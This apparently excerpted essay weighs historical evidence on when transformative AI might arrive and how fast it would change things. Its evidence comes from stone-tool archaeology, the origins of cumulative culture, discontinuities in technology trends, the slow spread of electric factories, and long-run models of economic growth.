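Yudkowsky's argument concerns the pace of change after AI becomes good at improving AI, and he didn't derive a date from it. When he was younger, he had used Moore's law to estimate when computers would match the brain, as Moravec did. Moravec's 1988 forecast of the computing power available in 2008 was fairly accurate, if anything a little low, but human-level AI didn't arrive with that power. By 2008 Yudkowsky thought his theory could support a claim like "Things should speed up here", but not a figure for how much. Hanson noted that he and Yudkowsky had not given conflicting dates for full AGI. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, even though progress so far didn't strongly suggest it would appear in the next few decades.

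Slow progress doesn't indicate when transformative AI will arrive either, just as the long wait before the Cambrian explosion didn't indicate when it would start. The value of k could be just below 1, where a small change would set off rapid growth, or it could stay below 1 for another fifty years.

Someone who could measure k and how fast it was rising would have grounds for predicting a date. Fermi could calculate that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers, because he understood the process and could measure it. The nearest equivalent for AI is METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing, but it is far less precise.

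## What does the history of human tool-making suggest?

AI researchers have no gauge of progress like the layers Fermi could count in his reactor, so some people look for one in the history of technology. That history begins with stone tools. Hominins, the branch of the apes that leads to us, have struck sharp flakes from rocks for at least 3.3 million years, about ten times as long as our own species has existed. For most of that time, the tools barely changed.

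| Years ago | Earliest firm evidence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Deliberately struck stone flakes, at Lomekwi 3 in Kenya |
| 2.9 million | Oldowan tools: simple flakes struck from a stone held in the hand |
| 1.75 million | Acheulean tools: handaxes and cleavers, worked on both sides |
| 900,000 | Prepared cores: stones shaped in advance so that a large flake of a planned form comes off |
| About 300,000 | Levallois tools, made with a more refined prepared-core method |
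| 12,000–11,000 | Domesticated cereals |
| 8,200 | Copper mining |
| 7,000 | Copper smelting |

The dates for stone tools come from Key (2026), *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. The date for cereals comes from *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small societies get their food. The copper dates come from *The origin of Neolithic copper on the central Northern European plain*, which covers Europe. People also worked copper early in the Levant and Iran, and *The earliest lead ore processing in Europe* concludes that no single region can be identified as the place where copper casting began.

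The gaps between the dates don't shrink steadily. The first is 400,000 years and the next is over a million. The two after that are roughly 850,000 and 600,000 years, and the gaps don't shrink to thousands of years until farming. The first gap is uncertain, because the oldest tools archaeologists have found are unlikely to be the oldest that hominins made. Key used the spacing of known sites to estimate that deliberate flaking began about 3.9 million years ago. Even before that, hominins may have used naturally sharp stones.

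### A very long plateau

Recent finds make the early record look even more static. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes tools from three layers at Namorotukunan, Kenya, dated to 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years ago. The climate became drier and more variable over those 300,000 years, but the toolmakers kept choosing particular kinds of rock and working them in much the same way.

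Toolmakers elsewhere don't seem to have lost the skill either. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected the dates of 91 Oldowan sites across Africa and found four gaps of about 90,000 to 180,000 years. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, no gap was too long to fit the spacing of the sites before or after it, so they infer that hominins made stone tools continuously from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. The tests compared each gap with only five or ten dates at a time, so they could have missed a real break. Key and colleagues also accept that hominins might have repeatedly forgotten and reinvented flake-making, though they think social learning is more likely.

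The Acheulean lasted even longer. Moncel, Cucart‐Mora and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Acheulean?*, call it the longest cultural period in human history, at more than 1.75 million years. That is about 70,000 generations of 25 years. According to *The Victoria West*, the archaeologist Glynn Isaac saw the lack of innovation over such a long time as part of a "great puzzle".

Part of the answer is that technology changed more than the handaxes alone show. Key lists systematically made bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago and definite use of fire by 780,000 years ago. The handaxes also changed. *The earliest elephant-bone tool from Europe* describes an early and a late phase, each fairly stable, with a "step change" between them. The name "Acheulean" also covers a lot of variety. Moncel and colleagues report that some 20 specialists at a Paris workshop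 in November 2025 found that the term meant different things to them.

More radically, *The acheulean handaxe* (Corbey, Jagich and colleagues, 2016) suggests that genes partly controlled the form of handaxes, as with a bird's song. This would explain the stability well, because the design could change only as fast as the genes did. But Corbey and colleagues offered the idea to provoke debate, and most archaeologists think toolmakers learned from one another.

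### When did tools outgrow a single inventor?

Learning from others isn't enough for technology to accumulate. Many animals learn local traditions from one another, but those traditions stay simple. Culture is cumulative when each generation adds to what it received, until the result is something no one person could have invented alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* calls this the "ratchet effect".

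Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date the beginning of this process. They broke each method of making stone tools down into its separate steps and counted them. To find out how complex a method can become without cumulative culture, they looked at tools used by chimpanzees and other primates, at stones flaked by inexperienced people and at stones flaked at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

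| Period | Steps needed | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlapping and slightly above it |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Mostly far above it |

The most complex toolmaking method of the second period had one more step than that of the first, and the most complex method of the third had eleven more than that of the second. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

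The date is a minimum, because counting the steps in stone-working leaves out wood, hide and other materials that have rotted away. Prepared cores 900,000 years old hint at an earlier start. Still, other evidence points to roughly the same period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the first cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because toolmakers then began fixing stone points to wooden handles. Attaching a handle this way is very hard to learn just by watching, especially if it involves making an adhesive.

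Paige and Perreault's result also helps explain the long Oldowan plateau. If one hominin could work out the whole method alone, later generations had little to build on. Key and colleagues would then have found much the same continuity whether hominins copied the method or kept reinventing it.

After the threshold, tools became complex much faster than before, but farming still took almost 600,000 years to appear. People in at least eleven regions then domesticated plants or animals independently, with the first cases clustered around the end of the last ice age. The similar timing in places with little or no contact suggests that a shared condition, perhaps the climate, had been holding farming back, though archaeologists disagree on the explanation. If a shared condition was the obstacle, people 50,000 years ago could have been quite capable of farming, and a forecaster could not have told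 from their tools when it would begin.

### From chimpanzees to people

A better-known argument is based on only the start and end of this record. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated around six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yet there are now about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends on human decisions. Yudkowsky, who also used this comparison in his 2008 debate with Hanson, infers that if a modest change to an ape's brain made so much difference, a modest change to an AI system might turn it from a helpful tool into something far more capable than people.

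In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution had hardly selected chimpanzees for the ability to invent things or pass on knowledge, because being slightly better at either would help them very little. A chimpanzee does well by finding food and mates and getting along with its group. There may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things but were never selected for. When conditions changed and those abilities became more useful, they could improve very quickly.

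AI developers, on the other hand, try to make their systems useful at every stage. They look for simple changes that would make a system much more useful and adopt them immediately, so large improvements shouldn't accumulate unnoticed. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, though much faster than most people expect.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thought it depended on two claims. He put the chance that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture at roughly 50 percent, and the chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems at roughly 30 percent. If the reply needs both claims and they are independent, these estimates imply a 15 percent chance that it is right. But Ngo said he had moved only slightly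 towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the argument covers just a small part of what matters.

The 15 percent is also hard to interpret. If simple changes could make chimpanzees more capable, that would help Christiano explain why humans advanced so suddenly, but it would also show that simple changes can have enormous effects. The implication for AI depends on whether developers would find such a change early, while its effect was still small.

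Ngo's most interesting point concerns why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gave 45 percent to Christiano's explanation, that evolution didn't select for it directly. But he gave 40 percent to the possibility that culture isn't much use until a species has other skills, such as a good memory and the ability to copy accurately. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The average number of learners before one gets it wrong, counting the one who fails, is

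1 / (1 − p).

A skill copied with 90 percent accuracy reaches 10 learners on average, compared with 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. So a steady improvement in copying makes culture abruptly more valuable. If AI has similar thresholds, steady improvements to AI systems could also produce a sudden change. The effect would be less abrupt if it came at different times for different skills, which seems likely because catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house.

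The remaining 15 percent covered the chance that culture was too complex for chimpanzees to evolve without better general abilities first. This would also favour a fast takeoff, because an AI system with the right general abilities might acquire important new skills quickly.

Ngo doubted that developers would do much better than evolution at spotting what they had missed. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*, many AI researchers dismissed neural networks, which later became the basis of the field. Researchers also design only the outline of modern systems. Training sets the details, which nobody understands well, and may reward whatever is easiest to measure instead of what developers want. If a new idea matters more when more computing power is available, finding it only after years of growth in computing would cause a larger jump.

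So far, events fit Christiano's view better. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown along a fairly regular curve, and companies have sold each generation of systems as it came. One reason, which Ngo himself gives, is that people can fill in for what a system can't do, so it can be useful long before it can do a whole job. An animal, by contrast, dies if it lacks an essential skill. The smooth progress is therefore weaker evidence of what will happen once systems no longer need people to fill the gaps.

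### Did culture open a closed channel?

In 2023 Quintin Pope, who also works on AI, gave a different explanation for the human leap. Like Yudkowsky, he starts from the fact that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. He says only genes carried information to the next generation until humans began passing on knowledge through culture. Pope thinks the advance that followed was so fast because culture preserved a huge amount of learning that had always been lost before.

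He supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a generation of 20 years. In that time, natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what people learn, about 120,000 adjustments survive, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

Pope argues that AI has no comparable reserve. Developers don't let a system learn billions of things, then delete it and keep only a slight change to its design. They do train each new model from scratch, but each one uses far more computation than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models combined would have used about a ninth as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + … = 1/9). Recovering all of that work would be a modest gain, far less than a factor of 100,000. Pope concludes that human evolution gives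 no evidence about sudden jumps in AI. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI could speed up AI research or seek out its own training data, but he would judge this from what AI systems are doing.

The factor of 100,000 is much too neat because it assumes that one small change in one brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection across a whole species, which nobody has measured. It also fits the stone tools poorly. At that rate, ten years of culture would achieve as much as a million years of evolution, yet Oldowan tools stayed much the same for over a million years, even though most archaeologists believe their makers learned from one another. Pope could answer that early hominins copied too little, or too badly, for improvements to build up, but the factor wouldn't explain what later changed.

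Jan Kulveit makes a related objection in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals had many ways to influence the next generation besides genes, including teaching, conditions in the womb and lasting changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons are "mirror neurons", which respond both when a monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another monkey do it. Kulveit takes these as a sign that a high-capacity channel for imitation had already evolved. If so, it would be strange for animals to leave such a large benefit unused. One reader replied that without language none of these channels can carry general knowledge about the world. Monkeys are also poor imitators despite their mirror neurons, so the channel may be much narrower than Kulveit suggests.

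Kulveit proposes instead that culture became a second evolutionary process once ideas began to spread faster than they died out. Through this process, people then discovered fire, symbolic language and trade, among other things. In Kulveit's toy example, an ancestor who repeats the right 128 bits of information gains a 50 percent advantage in survival and reproduction. The capacity to pass on 128 bits could exist for a million years with no effect, until somebody hits on the right ones. An explanation like this would also allow for sudden jumps in AI.

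We can't tell which account is right by studying modern people, because thousands of generations of living with culture have since changed human brains. Kulveit compares this to dogs. Chihuahuas differ greatly from modern wolves, but this doesn't mean that the chihuahua's ancestors were already unusually loyal and harmless. Kulveit is right that Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human leap. But if nobody knows the cause, the leap is also poor evidence that AI will make one, since it mainly shows that such leaps are possible.

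### How often does later technology jump?

Recorded history has many more cases, with dates and measurements. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts looked for inventions that were far ahead of the previous trend, and she describes the results in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*. The project measured each jump in years. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and suddenly rose by 150, this counted as a jump of about 150 years. The threshold for a large jump was 100 years. In 37 technological trends, Grace found ten events that passed it and clearly broke with what came before:

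| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span |
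| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached by a man-made object |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance |

Another five events were clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best guess at the trend, but the trend was too unclear for Grace to be confident.

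Nuclear weapons show how large a jump can be. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That increase equals about 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found ten jumps in 37 trends, but the trends were not a random sample. They came from 21 case studies of potentially discontinuous progress, so jumps must be less common in technology in general. Many of the trends also cover centuries, so even in these fields a large jump in any given decade was unlikely.

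Some of the jumps mattered little in practice. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and never filled its holds. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for a message of more than 1,400 words. Germany seems to have built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and the altitude of its shells was a side effect. This fits Christiano's claim that technology changes abruptly on measures that nobody is trying to improve. Nuclear weapons fit it less well, since armies had always wanted more powerful explosives.

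The *Great Eastern* also shows the risk of extending curves. The size of British warships had been growing faster and faster, on a path that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against this curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early instead of about 400. But ship sizes didn't keep following the curve, and by many measures it took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

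The most useful cases for forecasting are the ones where a hidden trend crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace thinks the missile jump was predictable in much the same way. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey must move extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could have estimated when the jump would come.

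AI could produce a jump of this kind if a job requires many skills and employers need a human until a system has all of them. The skills could improve gradually for years while the number of fully automated jobs stayed near zero. To predict the date, a forecaster would have to know which skills are missing and how fast they are improving, much as the rocket watcher had to know the range and the speed. But AI doesn't have a strong record of large jumps. Grace found no robust one for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom.

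### Why did electric factories take so long?

A sudden invention can take decades to change an economy. Electricity is the standard example, mainly because of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but American factories did not get most of the productivity gains until the 1920s.

Old factories had one large steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the work unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then put the machines in the order the work required, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But they needed new factories and people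 who knew how to design them, and they had little reason to tear down an old factory that still made money.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, draw on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and the slow process of people and organisations adapting to them. They think this adaptation limits how fast AI can transform the economy, so they expect the transformation to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

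One reply is that people are taking up AI far faster than they took up electricity. Huge numbers of people were using ChatGPT within months of its launch, and nobody had to rebuild a factory or run a cable to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a tool is different from relying on it. Their answer was reasonable in 2025, when the systems could do much less, but it would be weaker if heavy use followed soon after the systems improved.

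The delay of about forty years also overstates how long adoption alone took. Electricity was expensive at first, and engineers were still developing good small motors, so factory owners in 1890 couldn't have bought what was available in 1920. Some of AI's delay may likewise pass before transformative AI arrives, if we start counting when an early version appears. Companies that have already reorganised their work around weaker systems could switch to better ones quickly. AI that could do a whole job might also need less reorganisation than an electric motor did, because it could use the same software and instructions as the person it replaced.

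Electrification is good evidence against assuming that an economy will change as soon as a technology exists, but much weaker evidence about when the technology will exist. An AI company can use its own systems for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them, although it needs enough customers or patient investors to pay for the computing power.

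## Does the long record of economic growth point to an early date?

Economic growth has sped up enormously over thousands of years. Around AD 1 the world economy needed roughly a thousand years to double, but it last doubled between 2000 and 2019. If growth speeds up again on that scale, transformative AI is a plausible cause, so some forecasters use the growth record to estimate when it will arrive. This method doesn't require them to choose which events count as milestones. But they disagree about whether growth sped up in a few steps or along one smooth curve, and this affects the date they estimate.

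### Growth in steps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) divides the past two million years into three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Most of its figures come from DeLong (1998), who estimated early output largely from population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Hanson added an earlier mode for comparison, the growth of the largest animal brains.

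| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 |

To estimate the next growth rate, Hanson assumed that the next mode will be faster than industry by a ratio similar to the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by the earlier ratios of 152, 246 and 144 gives doubling times of 15, 9 and 16 days. An economy that doubled every 15 days would grow more than ten-million-fold in a year, and Hanson expected such growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

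To estimate the date, Hanson assumed that industry will last for about as many of its own doublings as the earlier modes did. Farming dominated for nearly 6,900 years, or 7.6 doublings. The same number of industrial doublings takes just under 48 years, which gives a date of 2067 when counted from 2020. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings, which gives 2075, and the 16 doublings of brain size give 2120. Hanson also counted doublings of total output instead. By that count, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, based on foraging and farming, or in 2072, based on brain size.

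These estimates rest on very few cases. The economy has changed growth mode only twice, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, and the third ratio compares an economy with the size of animals' brains. Even if the next ratio comes from the same distribution as the first three, there is a 50% chance that it will be the largest or smallest of the four, which would put the result outside the range of 9 to 16 days. The estimated date is based only on foraging and farming, so by the same reasoning there is a two in three chance that the true date falls outside the range from 2067 to 2075.

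The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. Hanson's alternative adds up four exponential curves and fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. It splits the industrial era into a mode that doubles every 58 years and one that doubles every 15. The next doubling time could then be anything from about 18 days to four years, and the sample dates are 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

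Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900. The three-mode version gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but moved the date when industry would dominate from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth rates. The 6.3-year doubling time is itself a forecast, though, because the world economy has never doubled that fast. Hanson thought the economy was still slowly speeding up towards that rate.

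Hanson's window for the next mode has also moved. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998, Hanson (1998) gave it about 50 years to arrive, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By 2004 he was allowing another seventy years, in a passage that Econlib (2004) quotes. He was more cautious in the abstract of his December 2000 version than in either of these, writing that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

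### One accelerating curve

The other possibility is that farming and industry were bumps on a single accelerating curve. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives a mechanism for this. In its model, better ways to produce food let the population grow until income per person falls back to subsistence. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size, and everyone can use each new idea, so twice as many people make technology improve twice as fast. Better technology then supports more people, so the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

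The data fit this roughly. In Kremer's figures, the world's population was 5 million in 5000 BC and growing by 0.03 percent a year. In 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by 2 percent a year, so it was about 600 times as large but growing only about 67 times as fast. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with more land, and hence more people at the start, had faster technological change. This is useful evidence for the mechanism because it doesn't depend on fitting one curve to one history.

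A more general equation doesn't require exact proportionality. If Y is output and a and b are constants,

dY/dt = aY^(1+b).

Dividing by Y shows that the growth rate is aY^b. If b is 0, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If b is above 0, a bigger economy grows faster. Each doubling of output then takes less time than the last by a fixed ratio, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, as with the shrinking gaps between milestones. Solving the equation gives

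Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt,

where Y₀ is output today and t is the number of years from now. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero after a finite time, at which point Y is infinite. Because aY₀^b is today's growth rate, this time is

years left = 1 / (b × today's growth rate).

An economy growing at 4 percent a year with b = 0.5 would have 50 years left.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a version of this equation that includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He found that b was about 0.55. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. These figures assume that the equation is right.

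Roodman didn't believe that output would become infinite, but in a less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he took the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either grow explosively, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. When he added natural resources to a simulation, the boom used them up and output crashed. He also checked whether the model could have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulated histories, while the four most recent values, all since 1990, were low compared with the simulations. That pattern is unlikely if the Industrial Revolution was just random variation around a smooth curve.

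Other fits of this kind give quite different dates. The best one in the 2000 version of Hanson's paper reached infinity in 2004, though it fitted the data much less well than his growth modes did. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gives 2052, plus or minus ten years.

### How good are the ancient figures?

World output in 5000 BC can only be estimated. Roodman's first value is 4 million people multiplied by 400 dollars a year, a standard estimate of subsistence income. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced such numbers to their sources and reported that Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence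 that this continued an older trend. He thought a one-off change fitted at least as well, and that the best archaeological data were weakly in tension with steady acceleration.

Paul Christiano, who disagreed with much of this, accepted that the early data were very poor. He pointed out that a 1.5-fold error in the AD 1 population would be enough to remove one of the apparent accelerations. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so the doubling time falls from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to about 1,130 years after it. If the AD 1 population was instead 1.5 times as large, or 255 million, the doubling time rises from about 1,670 years to about 2,040.

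But Christiano didn't think that bad data favoured steps. A series of separate modes needs more adjustable numbers than a smooth curve, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that growth after 1500, where the data are better, looks like continuous acceleration. Work on productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, suggests otherwise. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) also found strong evidence for constant amounts. The percentage growth rate would therefore tend to fall between steps.

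In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky says he thinks the dispute matters less than it seems to, because Hanson's steps and Roodman's curve both imply a dramatic acceleration this century. He sees no strong reason, though, for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. The dispute does affect how to interpret a period of steady growth. On a smooth curve, the growth rate should keep rising as the economy gets bigger, so several decades of steady growth are evidence against the forecast. If growth comes in steps, steady growth is normal until the next step. Hanson's view is therefore harder to refute, but forecasters who hold it would have less warning of an acceleration.

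### What happened when birth rates fell?

The smooth curve has fitted badly for half a century. According to a passage quoted in *Hyperbolic growth*, a page on Gwern's website, the world economy was growing by about 6 percent a year in 1965, but after doubling three times it was growing by only about 3.5 percent. With Roodman's b of 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, to about 19 percent. Scott Alexander discusses the slowdown in his Slate Star Codex essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019).

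Kremer's fuller model explains why this would happen. Eventually technology improves faster than the population can grow, so income per person rises. Above a certain income, people tend to have fewer children, and population growth slows. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. More output no longer led to more people, so it no longer led to more inventors in the same way.

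Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that AI could restore this feedback, which he says broke down around 1880 in the leading economies. Output per person in those economies has grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year since around 1900. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, an economy could use its output to build more computers, which would add workers. Those workers would produce more ideas, which would again raise output.

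Roodman gives a simple example of how powerful this could be. Suppose that one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output, and that in each generation every input grows by as much as the economy produced. After one generation there are two units of each input. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. Each input then grows by 4 units, to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36, so output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If labour no longer grows with output, the remaining inputs may not be enough to keep growth accelerating.

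One objection is that growth hasn't sped up for a long time, even though there are more inventors. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that the population has quadrupled since 1880 but growth rates have not. Davidson's explanation is that ideas get harder to find, so the number of researchers has had to keep growing to hold growth steady. To speed growth up, AI would therefore have to add researchers faster than research gets harder. A few tasks that machines can't do could also slow everything else down. Davidson concluded that world growth of more than 30 percent a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also highly plausible, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

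Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to reject Cotra's estimate of about even odds of transformative AI by 2050. Davidson found that it didn't, but he wasn't trying to calculate when AI would arrive. In a survey he cites, the economists all thought it at least 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100, but the survey gave them no information about AI or about growth before 1900.

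Davidson's argument also makes it harder to use the curve as evidence of an early date. With birth rates falling, growth can accelerate as it once did only if something like AI supplies the missing workers. Anyone who extends the curve to 2047 is therefore assuming that such AI will arrive in time, and can't use the curve to show that it will.

### Would the pattern survive a different history?

Stuart Armstrong's *Non-causal models* (2012) suggests a way to test forecasts that extend a pattern without explaining it. The test is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently in some way the model ignores. If this would change only the forecast or only the real outcome, the model is fragile.

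Hanson's modes do badly on this test. Suppose that a better climate or more nutritious wild plants had led people to start farming 2,000 years earlier, but industry had still come when it did. The economy would have doubled 2.2 more times during the farming era, so Hanson's rule would put the next mode 14 years later, in about 2081. It is hard to see why an earlier start to farming should delay AI. Armstrong also imagines humans descended from a hibernating species, whose brains might be easy to preserve and scan. People might then have copied brains into computers by the 1960s or 1970s, even though Hanson's inputs would have been the same.

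Armstrong found Moore's law much harder to break. Intel could have gone bankrupt early, or people could have missed some use for computers, but it isn't clear that either would have stopped chips from improving. The law had already held through several changes of technology. Armstrong and Sotala thought it depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

Readers of Armstrong's post raised some good objections. Armstrong had suggested that the ancient Greeks could have started an industrial revolution, since they had mathematicians and simple steam engines. One reader replied that if those were the critical ingredients, the Greeks would have had an industrial revolution. Farming also arose independently in many regions, which suggests that its timing was less accidental than it looks. Another reader thought the test really measured the number of cases, because Moore's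 law was based on about 25 doublings and Hanson's theory on only four modes. The result depends on what we already believe about history, and Armstrong and Sotala recommend the test for finding hidden assumptions, not for ruling models out.

Roodman's simulations are a similar test of the smooth curve. He ran many histories forward from 10,000 BC, each subject to random shocks. Growth sped up in nearly all of them, but in one the economy reached infinite size by 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. The median date was 1527. So the shocks changed the date much more than the general pattern. The range around 2047 is narrow mainly because Roodman started from the known size of the economy in 2019 and assumed that an economy's size determines its growth.

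### What would a new acceleration look like?

If the world economy were following the smooth curve, it would be growing much faster by now. With b = 0.55 and infinite output in 2047, the simple equation implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and about 9 percent by the end of 2026. The economy doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is growth of less than 4 percent a year. At Davidson's threshold of 30 percent a year, it would double in less than three years.

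Slow growth is much weaker evidence about whether a step is coming. Christiano describes how a step could begin with an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If that sector made up 0.1 percent of the economy and doubled every year, it would at first add only about a tenth of a percentage point to growth, too little to notice in the national figures. It would reach a tenth of the economy in about seven years. In Hanson's illustration, the economy goes from a barely noticeable change to a new mode in about six years. But he also warned that sectors growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them, so rapid growth in the AI industry doesn't by itself show that a new mode has begun.
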